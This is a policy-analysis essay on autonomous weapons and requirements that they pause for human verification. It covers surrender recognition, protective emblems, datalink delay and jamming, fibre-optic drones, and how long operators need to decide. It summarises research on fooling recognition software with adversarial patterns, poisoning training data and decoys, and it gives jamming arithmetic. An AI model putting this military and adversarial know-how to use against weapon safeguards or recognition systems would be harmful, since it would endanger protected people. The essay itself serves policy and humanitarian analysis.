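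The best response to a false surrender is to hold fire, keep the person in view and call troops to capture them. Soldiers 3 km away, walking at 5 km/h, would need 36 minutes to arrive, which is nearly the whole 40-minute endurance of a Lancet-3. The weapon would therefore usually need a working datalink and a second drone to take over the watch. The troops also risk being tricked, as soldiers taking prisoners always have. If nobody can come, the weapon should save the video, time and position before it leaves. Some people who fake surrender will then escape, and whoever drafts the rule has to accept these mistaken decisions to hold fire.

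### Tricks that work on software

People can also deceive the recognition software itself. A detector learns which visual features usually go with a tank or a person, and these may not be the features a human would use. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test of a system that had spent six days learning to detect US Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded without special knowledge of the software, by moving in ways that were not in its training data.

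An opponent with access to the software, or to similar software, can search for a pattern that changes its output. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from different positions. An image classifier identified it as a rifle in 82 of the photographs and as a turtle in two. For a weapon, mistaking a harmless object for a threat is more dangerous than the reverse. However, the team used an ordinary research classifier and knew exactly how it worked.

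The method also works from above. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) put printed patterns on or around parked cars and filmed them from overhead. The patterns made the detector substantially worse at finding the cars. Distance and changes in light and weather make such patterns harder to use outdoors, so a pattern that works in one setting may fail in another. Most of these patterns also target daylight cameras and would not by themselves change an engine's heat or a radar echo.

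Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) warn in *A next-generation protective emblem* that an opponent could also work out which postures or movements a weapon treats as signs of protection, then train soldiers to perform them. To a human, the soldiers might not look as if they were surrendering. The team also describes data poisoning, in which someone adds manipulated examples to the training data to give the finished software a hidden weakness. This matters because the team suggests collecting training images from internet videos, games and films, where tampering is hard to rule out.

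#### Defences against an opponent who adapts

Many defences look good until somebody designs an attack specifically to beat them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on making it harder for an attacker to calculate which changes to an image would fool the classifier. The paper's attacks beat six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen of the defences selected for the study, most of which had already passed tests that their inventors thought were tough enough.

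The method that held up best was adversarial training, in which the software learns from manipulated images as well as normal ones. Hinck and colleagues recommend a version in which a second program keeps producing deceptive images for the first to learn from. In the 2018 comparison, a classifier trained this way got 47 per cent of small test images right under attack. By 2024 the best published result on the same kind of test was about 74 per cent. But the attacker in those tests could make only tiny changes to each image, a limit that doesn't apply to someone who paints a vehicle or drapes a sheet over it.

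Simpler defences may be the most useful for a pause-and-verify requirement. One is to rely on acts that a person can't fake without giving up an advantage. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes trials by two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, of software that labels white flags, raised hands and guns separately. The software could then be designed to look for a sequence in which a person holds a gun, discards it and raises both hands away from it. A pretender who completes that sequence has at least disarmed for the moment. The paper shows sample images but gives no error rates.

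It also proposes rules for the training data. Developers would have to protect images and labels from tampering, avoid building on software from unverified sources, and hand over all the training data with the finished system so that the buyer could rebuild it. These rules would make data poisoning harder to carry out and easier to trace, but they would not prevent physical deception, such as the use of cardboard boxes.

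#### Decoys

Decoys can work without exploiting a software flaw because they look like the target. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden replicas of Ukraine's American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. Hitting a dummy in an empty field wastes a missile, but it is not a wrong strike, since the dummy belongs to an army and has no legal protection. Decoys become a humanitarian problem if civilians are nearby or if the deception makes a protected object look like a target.

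Decoys are more expensive to build when a weapon checks several properties. The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell that finds its own targets, uses infrared and radar sensors to compare an object's shape, material and temperature with its target profile. According to Hinck and colleagues, it attacks if two of the three match, and no operator has to confirm. As an invented example, suppose that a real tank has a 90 per cent chance of matching on each property, a decoy has a 50 per cent chance, and the matches are independent. The two-out-of-three rule would accept 97 per cent of tanks and 50 per cent of decoys. Requiring all three matches would reduce the share of decoys accepted to 12.5 per cent, but the shell would then reject 27 per cent of real tanks.

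### Surrender beacons

Armies could give people a signal that software can easily read, instead of making software better at interpreting people. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the Red Cross, point out that Additional Protocol I already provides for light and radio signals that identify medical aircraft and ships. The Red Cross had concluded by the 1970s that a visible emblem was no longer enough.

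Sparrow considers having every military unit carry a surrender beacon, which would send an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Any autonomous weapon that received the signal would hold fire. The weapon would need only a radio receiver, so darkness and smoke would matter much less. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, and a similar signal could identify a ship that had become a hospital ship. It is harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying a beacon, let alone every soldier, and he thinks it "wildly implausible" that insurgents would equip their members.

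A beacon also has to show *who* is surrendering. At the wavelength of ordinary Wi-Fi, about 12 cm, a single antenna 10 cm wide pointed at someone 200 m away picks up signals from an area more than 200 m across. Several antennas working together can narrow that area, or the beacon can transmit its own coordinates. But satellite positioning is typically accurate only to within a few metres, so one soldier's beacon could still shield everyone in the same trench.

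Sparrow does not specify any authentication, and without it an enemy could record the signal once and replay it from anywhere. To prevent this, each device could send a message containing the time and place, with a digital signature, a code that only its secret key can produce. An old recording would then fail the check. But a signature proves only that the message came from an approved device. An army that wanted to feign surrender could send false signals with valid signatures, because it issues the devices itself.

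Whiteflag, an open protocol for messages between warring parties and humanitarian organisations, has the same limit. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* suggests that soldiers could use it to surrender by beacon or text message. Recipients can verify who sent a message, and Whiteflag records each one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very difficult to alter, so nobody could later deny that it existed. The paper acknowledges that the technology does not establish the sender's goodwill or integrity, and that digital surrender may need new laws against exploitation.

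Whiteflag's developers have tested the protocol on a trial version of Ethereum, a public blockchain, and rated it at level 5 on a nine-step scale of technical readiness. Speed would be an obstacle, because Ethereum now adds a new block of messages about every 12 seconds, while the small drone in the earlier example had 4 seconds before its commit point. The weapon would also need a network connection to read the blockchain. Whiteflag therefore seems better suited to telling a headquarters that a unit wants to surrender than to stopping a drone already on its way.

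The greatest difficulty with beacons is the person who doesn't have one. Weapons would still need to recognise ordinary gestures of surrender unless the world agreed that soldiers remain lawful targets until they switch on a beacon. Sparrow thinks such an agreement would be disastrous for troops whose beacon had broken or who had become separated from it. He still regards the question as open, because no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, despite the ban on denying quarter, and a designer who provides for an agreed beacon has arguably done enough.

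Under present law, the lack of a beacon signal is a weak defence for the designer of a weapon that attacks someone who is surrendering, because Article 41 does not make protection depend on carrying any equipment. A requirement could let a beacon stop an attack, but it should not let the weapon treat the lack of a signal as evidence that someone is still fighting.

### The cross-frequency emblem

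The red cross painted on a tent or vehicle has a weakness that has nothing to do with fraud. An infrared camera may not show the colour. Hinck and colleagues, who are based at German military institutions, propose an emblem that weapons could detect at several frequencies. Their most developed design protects a fixed site such as a hospital, and works in five steps:

1. The hospital continuously broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
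2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio request to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. When the tag replies, the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the protected zone.

Depending on distance, the radar signal could arrive up to 30 seconds before a missile does. That would leave time to abort, and possibly to evacuate a building.

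The database step might have prevented some attacks. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* discusses the 2015 American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and several Saudi-led strikes on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and were on lists of places not to attack, but people planning strikes at short notice made mistakes. A weapon that automatically checked the list would have given them another chance to notice those mistakes.

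Hinck and colleagues would authenticate the emblem with digital certificates like those that confirm a website's identity. A trusted authority would sign each certificate and could revoke it if someone misused the emblem, or even revoke every certificate belonging to the offending side. They prefer a central authority to a blockchain and suggest the Red Cross, which already has a similar role with the traditional emblem. A certificate normally takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, but a simple tag holds about 1 kilobyte, so the designers would have to shrink the certificate.

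Revocation and the database both depend on communications. A weapon that has lost its link could use a stored copy, but this would not include a field hospital set up that morning or the revocation of a certificate an hour earlier. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a human, which also requires a link. Someone could also block the hospital's radar signal, and a weapon that relied on it would classify the building as unprotected. False satellite signals might cause a similar failure by making the weapon miscalculate its own position.

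Misusing a protective emblem sent by radio would be more tempting than misusing a painted cross, because a false signal could stop an attack automatically. Even if a human could overrule the stop, the delay would give the defenders time to shoot at the waiting weapon. Misuse would also be harder to prove, because nobody can photograph a radio signal as they could a red cross on an ammunition store, and the weapon's owner might never learn why it turned back.

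The design does not work for people on foot. Medics cannot carry a radar transmitter, and their positions change too often for the database. Hinck and colleagues therefore suggest fitting every hand-held weapon in the world with an electronic tag. An autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as protected. The appeal is that a wounded or unarmed person would need no device. But soldiers could make themselves protected from autonomous weapons by removing the tags from their rifles, and an army that kept its tags would be broadcasting its soldiers' positions. The team doubts that this would make soldiers much easier to find than they already are. Every manufacturer would also have to take part, and somebody would have to retrofit all the rifles already in use.

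A tag also stays active after a soldier drops the rifle. To address this, Hinck and colleagues propose training software to recognise the movements of injured or surrendering people from tag data or images. That brings back most of the problems the emblem was supposed to avoid. The scheme is still only a design and has not had a field trial.

### Digital emblems

The most advanced of these projects, described in the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, is a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that military hackers could recognise and avoid them. It would not mark buildings, ambulances or people for drones. After almost four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a technology called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM).

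The ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July 2026, with partners that included Switzerland, Microsoft and the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Burkhalter (2026), in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, reported that the ICRC had unveiled a prototype. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* describes the remaining work as testing how people can deploy, find and verify the emblem in real conditions. It also stresses that the emblem creates no new legal protection.

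Technical standards are at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that develops the internet's technical rules, has had a group working on digital emblems since July 2025. The group must agree first on requirements, then on an architecture, and then on the protocol. It had planned to start the final review of the requirements in November 2025, but the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page still listed them as a draft in July 2026. The group had not adopted the specifications for ADEM, which were proposals from individuals.

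To read an emblem under the current plan, a computer would look up the domain name of the system it was about to attack, fetch any emblem attached to that name, and check the digital signatures. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for such a design. The attacker must be confident that a target cannot fake its protection. The design must also cope with stolen keys, for instance by revoking them or using credentials that soon expire, and address the risk that someone replays an emblem after its owner has removed it.

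Two of these requirements would also matter for weapons. The first is that checking an emblem must not alert its owner, who could otherwise use the check as a warning of attack. The cross-frequency design does not meet this requirement, because the weapon has to send a request to the hospital's tag. If an ammunition store carried a false emblem, the request would warn the people there of an attack, even if the weapon then detected the deception. A weapon that only listens for a signed broadcast would not give them this warning.

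Fainchtein and colleagues' other requirement is that no central authority control the use of the emblem. States and other competent bodies would authorise their own medical services, as they do with the painted cross, and each user could remove the emblem when displaying it seemed too dangerous. D'Cunha and Vignati defend the same approach, which conflicts with Hinck and colleagues' proposal to put the Red Cross in control. Local control helps a hospital that needs to hide, but a weapon would need a way to determine which of the enemy's authorities to trust.

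Fainchtein and colleagues also discuss proof that an emblem was present at the time of an attack. Only the attacker could provide evidence that it had verified the emblem. Under a pause-and-verify requirement, the weapon would therefore have to log every emblem it received and what it did in response.

The standards could eventually cover physical objects. In January 2026 the group's draft defined an asset as something digital, such as a server. By July the definition included "a place or thing", and the draft mentioned, as a possible later extension, chips attached to the objects they identify. But its section on the Geneva Conventions still covers only digital services. The group's charter also requires every emblem to identify its asset by an internet domain name, which a soldier in the field doesn't have.

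Extending the emblem to medics would be easier than extending it to people who surrender. A medic's status usually lasts for months, so an authority can confirm it in advance. A soldier may decide to surrender only seconds before the weapon arrives, which leaves no time for an authority to certify the decision.

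## Asking an operator over a jammed or delayed link

The drone pilots who spared Ruslan Anitin near Bakhmut understood from video that he was pleading, although he used no standard signal. Requiring operator approval would put a person in the pilots' position before every strike. This works only if a usable picture reaches the operator, and the operator's answer reaches the weapon, before the commit point.

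### From the camera to the operator and back

Suppose a weapon has selected a target and needs an operator's approval. Its camera records video, which it compresses because raw video is far too large for most radio links. It then transmits the video to the operator's equipment, which decodes and displays it. The operator decides and sends back an answer. Before acting on the answer, the weapon must confirm that it came from the operator, because otherwise an enemy could easily stop attacks by forging refusals or, worse, could forge an approval.

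The table adds up the delays for the small attack drone from the earlier examples, 5 km from its operator, and for a loitering munition that communicates through a geostationary satellite. Such a satellite stays about 36,000 km above one point on the equator, so a signal takes a quarter of a second to go up and come down again. The other entries are illustrative.

| Step | Small attack drone, direct radio | Loitering munition, geostationary satellite |
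|---|---|---|
| Record and compress the image | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Send the image | 20 ms | 270 ms |
| Decode and display it | 30 ms | 50 ms |
| Operator's decision | *D* | *D* |
| Send the answer | 10 ms | 260 ms |
| Confirm the answer and start to act on it | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | *D* + 0.13 s | *D* + 0.7 s |

The drone's first three entries add up to 100 milliseconds. *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen's account of a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, contrasts delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds, apparently for analogue and digital video, and reports that the difference can decide whether an attack succeeds. That is true for a pilot who steers by the video, because a drone flying at 30 m/s moves 2.4 m in the extra 80 milliseconds and may miss a doorway. The delay matters much less for an autonomous weapon, which steers itself and only needs an answer from the operator.

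If the drone identifies a person 4 seconds before its commit point, the operator has 3.9 seconds left after the link delay. If the operator has to see whether the person is carrying something, which the thermal camera could not show until 1.5 seconds before the commit point, about 1.4 seconds remain. The munition has 7 seconds in its final dive, and the satellite link delay takes up a tenth of that. The delay hardly matters while the munition is still circling.

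Other links fall between these two. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russian forces pair the Lancet with a reconnaissance drone, the Z-16, which relays the Lancet's signal. Radio waves cover 40 km in about a seventh of a millisecond, so distance adds almost no delay. A digital relay that decodes and resends the signal might add 20 milliseconds each way. Satellites in low orbit, some 550 km up, typically give consumers a round trip of 25 to 60 milliseconds, which would cut the munition's total to *D* plus about a quarter of a second.

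Delays are far longer underwater. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound takes almost 7 seconds to travel 10 km, so a question and answer would take over 13 seconds. This is one reason some heavy torpedoes trail a wire back to the submarine.

### Why links fail near the target

For most weapons, delay is a small problem compared with losing the link. The usual cause of a lost link is jamming, or drowning a radio signal in noise. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that defenders find the frequencies an operator is using and broadcast a stronger signal on them.

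Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, which favours whoever is closer to the receiver:

*jammer's advantage = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²*

If the jammer and the operator transmit at equal power, a drone 5 km from its operator and 500 m from the jammer receives jamming 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. At 50 m from the jammer, the jamming is 10,000 times stronger. Defenders usually put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, so the link is worst when the drone is close enough for its camera to show a person's hands.

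Frequency hopping makes a link harder to jam. If the link jumps unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that cannot follow has to spread its power over all of them, so only a hundredth falls on the channel in use. That cancels the jammer's advantage over the signal at 500 m, but at 50 m the jamming is again 100 times stronger than the signal. Schwennesen found that Ukrainian control links that switch channels and use several receivers had proved remarkably resistant to jamming.

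He describes video as the weaker part. The video receiver is with the operator, far from the target, so a small jammer in a trench may not affect it. But Russia also places powerful jammers on high ground well behind the front, and they fill the operator's screen with static. If a jammer transmits with 25 times the drone's power from twice as far away, its signal reaches the operator about six times stronger than the drone's. The operator can point a directional antenna at the drone, but this helps less if the jammer lies in the same direction, as it often will.

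### Hills, trees and the horizon

A link can also fail without any jamming, because the ground gets in the way. Over flat land, the greatest distance at which two antennas have a clear path between them is roughly:

*distance in km = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other)*

with both heights in metres. For an operator with a 2 m antenna and a munition 40 km away, the path is clear as long as the munition stays above about 70 m. In the 45-degree dive described earlier, it drops below that height 98 m from the target. The commit point was 75 m from the target, so the operator loses contact about 0.4 seconds before the last moment for calling off the attack.

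Real ground is rarely so flat. A line of trees 20 m high and 200 m in front of the target weakens or blocks the signal to anything below about 20 m on the far side. A drone approaching at that height will lose its link as it starts to descend.

Drone pilots routinely lose their link. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the camera's view. Pilots up to 10 km away lost contact as their drones neared the ground. They sometimes worked around this by climbing, aiming the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it the rest of the way. In such an attack, the pilot loses the video before the drone is close enough to show the target in much detail.

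A relay drone 500 m up has a clear path to a ground antenna almost 100 km away, and can reach weapons behind trees and buildings from above. A satellite does the same from higher up, but the weapon must carry a suitable antenna and the power to run it, which is easier for larger drones. Weapons can also use mobile phone networks. Schwennesen reports that Ukrainian teams connect flight controllers directly to mobile modems for long-range attacks. The defending side can switch the network off, but this also disrupts service for its own population.

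### Video, a still or a summary

A jammed link may still carry something. The most data that a radio channel can carry without errors depends on its bandwidth and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise:

*greatest data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)*

In the example of the jammer on high ground, the jamming signal arrived six times stronger than the drone's video, so a channel 10 MHz wide could carry at most about 2 megabits per second. Ordinary compressed video needs about 3 megabits per second, but 2 is enough for a still picture every half second. Real equipment falls well short of this limit.

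The table shows how long different messages would take to send at that rate and over two worse links. The cropped image is a 100-by-100-pixel piece of a thermal picture. At 54 m, it would show a person about 50 pixels high and a little of the ground on either side.

| Message | Size | At 2 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds of video | 12 Mbit | 6 s | 2 min | 20 min |
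| One full still | 800 kbit | 0.4 s | 8 s | 80 s |
| Cropped image of the target | 40 kbit | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | 4 s |
| Summary in text | 0.8 kbit | under 1 ms | 8 ms | 0.08 s |

Compressing video more heavily would also make it fit, but small details such as a rifle are among the first things to disappear.

Sending a still image instead of video saves a great deal of time, but Boettcher and colleagues found that people are much harder to identify in stills. A single frame also cannot show that someone has just dropped a weapon. Four cropped images taken over two seconds might show this, and they would take 1.6 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. However, cropping could cut out the person's comrade a few metres away, who is waving a white cloth.

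A text summary, such as "one armed person, no sign of surrender", can get through almost any jammed or delayed link. But an operator who sees only the summary is approving the software's conclusion without evidence, and will not know if the software missed that the person had raised their hands. Summaries could be adequate for attacks on a radar or a warship, because the operator can check the target's identity against other reports. For attacks on people, a requirement should specify the lowest-quality picture on which an operator may approve a strike, and how old that picture may be.

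The operator's answer needs far less data than the picture the weapon sends. Even with jamming 10,000 times stronger than the operator's signal, the same formula allows about 1,400 bits per second in principle, and a yes or no with an authentication code could fit into 200 bits. The weapon's receiver is the one closest to the jammer, but it only has to pick up this short answer. A pilot steering an FPV drone has to send commands continuously, whereas an autonomous weapon needs only this one message, so designers could build a slow, very robust link for it.

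### What transmitting gives away

Every request for approval is also a radio signal that the enemy may detect. A serviceman or developer interviewed for Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, said that defenders who knew the frequency of a drone's analogue video could tune a portable receiver to it and see which target the drone was approaching. Digital links that hop between frequencies make this much harder, but they don't hide the transmission itself. A short burst containing one image exposes the weapon less than continuous video does.

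The operator is in danger too. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, Watling (2025) reports that Russian forces systematically hunt drone pilots. Teams flying reconnaissance drones may have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so they cannot move away quickly after transmitting.

Waiting also makes jamming more likely. A trainer from Ukraine's National Guard told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, that defenders cannot run jammers day and night because they are short of power and people. They first try to work out who is flying, then switch the jammers on. A skilled pilot can hit the target before that happens, but if the first attempt fails, the second is much harder. A weapon that circles while its operator studies the picture also gives the defenders time to start jamming, so a rule that requires both a pause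 and an answer by radio may cause the weapon to lose its link.

### How often drones lose their link in Ukraine

Radio problems ended more than a third of the flights Jajcay's team made in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025, according to his statistics. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the flights. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers without warning the team, and at least 3 per cent failed because another drone was using the same frequency.

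These figures come from one team that flew cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. Some losses were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flights into areas where jamming was almost certain, but the count leaves out missions that the team refused because of interference, weather or faults. Link failures also cluster, so an average doesn't reliably predict what will happen in a particular attack. Jajcay says that flying FPV drones was effectively impossible when the enemy's jammers were on.

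The Reset's *Drone Wars* gives a bleaker figure, with only about 30 per cent of Ukrainian drones getting through Russian defences. It attributes this to jamming, though gunfire and technical faults presumably account for some of the failures. A weapon that needed only a single yes or no from its operator should do better than either figure suggests, but nobody seems to have published a test of one under comparable jamming.

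One response has been to let software finish the attack. According to The Reset, half the drones that Ukraine bought in 2025 were meant to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than 1 per cent. Once a human has chosen the target, such software can keep a drone going after its link fails, according to CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

Purchases of such software don't show how much pilots rely on it. A Ukrainian drone commander told Watling that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". Pixel lock keeps the drone aimed at the patch of the image that the pilot has marked. The commander said it greatly reduced effectiveness except against certain targets. Watling lists air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. As of late 2025, the software was mainly a substitute for a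 lost link, and it worked poorly against people, who lack such regular outlines and are the targets that most need checking.

### Control through a cable

The other response has been to replace radio with optical fibre. The drone unwinds a glass thread behind it as it flies, and the thread carries full video to the operator and commands back to the drone. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through 20 km of fibre. There is no radio signal to jam, and the picture stays clear when the drone is behind a hill, inside a building or a metre above the ground.

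These drones have spread quickly. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported in September that they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share in April at 32 per cent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 per cent for Russia, without giving a source. The National Guard may use more of them than other forces do.

Range has been growing too. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km in January 2026 and cites later reports of 40 to 50 km, and of up to 65 km for Russian drones. In November, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reported that reels of fibre up to 100 km long were on sale in Russia, though this doesn't show that a drone can carry a reel that long into an attack. *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (NV, 2026)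 reported that Russia increased its use of fibre-controlled Molniya drones flying at a height of 50 m the same month.

The cable's heavy spool leaves less weight for the warhead. In the overgrown country around Kursk, Russian drones had to fly slowly to avoid catching their cables on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. A snagged cable can cause a complete loss of control, although it is unclear how often this happens. In mid-2025, Jajcay put the cost of a drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a radio-controlled one, and several pilots he spoke to resisted using cable drones. Watling notes that the enemy can also find and strike the pilots of cable drones.

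The most awkward limitation of a fibre-optic drone for a pause-and-verify requirement is that it cannot circle its target or double back without risking a tangle. This rules out the extra circle that gives a loitering munition time for another look. Hovering may not be possible either, because according to Jajcay ordinary FPV drones cannot really hover or fly slowly. But a fibre-optic drone can land. Both Jajcay and Molloy describe drones that sit beside a road for long periods, watching through the cable, and take off when a vehicle or a soldier appears. While the drone is on the ground, its operator has live video, no jamming and much more than 4 seconds. Most of that advantage disappears when the drone takes off to attack.

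### Whether approval defeats the purpose of autonomy

Sparrow considered requiring human permission to attack as a way around the difficulty of recognising surrender, and raised two objections. One is that the weapon would have to request permission for every attack. If it did so only in doubtful cases, its software would decide which cases were doubtful, and no operator would review the case of a surrendering soldier whom the software confidently misclassified as a fighter. This seems right. In the earlier example of 100 people surrendering, the 10 whom the check missed most need an operator, and a rule limited to doubtful cases might not help any of them.

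His more important objection is that autonomous weapons that need permission to fire lose two of their main advantages, the ability to react faster than people and the ability to fight where communications fail.

Link delays of 0.13 to 0.7 seconds do little to support the argument about speed, because nearly all the time goes on the operator's decision. The argument is strongest when many targets arrive at once. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that crews normally control the Phalanx directly and switch it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. Those threats are mostly missiles and aircraft, and the House bill already exempts defence against missiles and other munitions.

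The argument about communications was strong for radio-controlled drones in 2024 and 2025, when Jajcay's team lost more than a third of its flights to radio problems and sometimes could not fly at all. Since then, the National Guard's switch to fibre has shown that a force under heavy jamming can keep a person connected instead of handing the decision to software. Within about 25 km of the operator, where most attacks on individual soldiers take place, requiring approval now means some loss of payload and freedom of movement and some extra expense, but it no longer has to prevent attacks under jamming.

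Sparrow's objection holds up much better at longer ranges. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that would search for its own target after launch, in a region without communications, so nobody could overrule it. He considers such weapons increasingly important for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where US forces may not have reliable links. Requiring approval after launch would rule that missile out. But a rule that required approval only for attacks on people would not affect it, because its targets would be aircraft.

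The hard case is a munition that searches for troops beyond the reach of a cable. A relay or satellite may keep it connected, and it needs the link only for the few seconds it takes to send a picture and receive an answer. It can navigate, search and follow a target without a link, so it keeps much of the benefit of autonomy. If jamming blocks even that short exchange, a strict approval rule would make it hold fire, and its owner would have to forgo the attack.

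## Whether an operator can judge in the time available

For most weapons, sending a picture to the operator and an answer back takes less than a second. The rest of the available time is for the operator's decision, which the earlier delay calculation left as an unknown, *D*. If *D* is too short, the operator can do little except approve the proposed attack, so requiring approval doesn't protect anyone.

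In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

### What the proposal would require

The minimum would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could waive it if a mission required, with notice to Congress. They could also set a longer minimum, for instance where many civilians were present.

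Defensive systems that must fire without any delay would be exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar bombs.

The group says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which implies that an operator must approve each attack. But unless the statute treats an operator's failure to respond as a refusal, a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires would arguably comply.

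The rule would in effect limit the speed of a fast drone. The small attack drone in the earlier examples would have to slow from 30 to about 25 metres per second to give its operator five seconds instead of four. If the operator also had to tell a rifle from a tool, the limit would fall to about 8.5 metres per second, because the drone's thermal camera cannot show the difference until it is about 54 metres away.

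### Where the five seconds come from

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a scene, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that a ten-second delay can do harm. Five seconds is well within the three-to-ten-second range.

The evidence for three and seven seconds comes from research on drivers who take over from an automated car. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people at an engineering university animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as faster than, slower than or level with their own. Errors in the number of cars stopped falling once clips lasted about 7 seconds, and errors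 in position at about 12 seconds, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

Nobody in the experiment watched a clip for five seconds, and the results give only weak support to the idea that understanding grows steadily between three and seven seconds. Over that range, judgements of number, position and speed showed small average improvements of no more than 0.26 standard deviations, and a measure of the overall layout improved by 0.56. By comparison, judgements of speed improved by 1.69 between 3 and 20 seconds.

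In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general figure because the time needed depends strongly on how complex the traffic is. They say their results may underestimate that time, since the participants were alert and knew what was coming.

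Other driving experiments come closer to testing five seconds. Lu and colleagues cite one in which few drivers handled a hazard safely after 2 seconds' warning, while those given 5 or 8 seconds drove considerably more safely. In another, 50 people played a game on a tablet until the car told them to take over. Those given 4 seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the places where a hazard might appear, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along.

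So five seconds is much better than two for reacting to an obvious danger, but probably too short for finding a hidden one. A soldier with raised hands in the middle of a field is more like the obvious danger, and a wounded soldier half under a hedge is more like the hidden one.

The ten-second limit rests on a misreading of Bryant and Smith's 2011 paper *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Volunteers in that experiment played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game and were told to shoot only at enemies. They could consult a map of where friendly soldiers were, and they shot at friends more often when the map ran ten seconds behind. Nobody made them wait ten seconds before deciding, so the experiment does not show how long an operator should take. It shows the danger of old information, which makes it better evidence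 for limiting the age of a check.

Five seconds is therefore a reasonable guess at a bare minimum, and the group describes it in roughly those terms. The research does not show that five seconds is a better choice than four or eight.

### What the operator has to do

The operator has to notice the request, understand the scene, look for signs that the person is protected, decide, and press a button. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the operator was already watching the target. The times in the table are illustrative, except for the 7 seconds to understand the scene, which is how long Lu, Happee and de Winter say visually distracted drivers need.

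| Step | Already watching this target | Switching from another task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Understand the scene | Already done | 7 s |
| Look for signs of protection | 2 s | 8 s |
| Decide | 1 s | 3 s |
| Press the button | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Total | 4 s | 20 s |

Five seconds might suit the first operator. It would leave the second still working out who is where.

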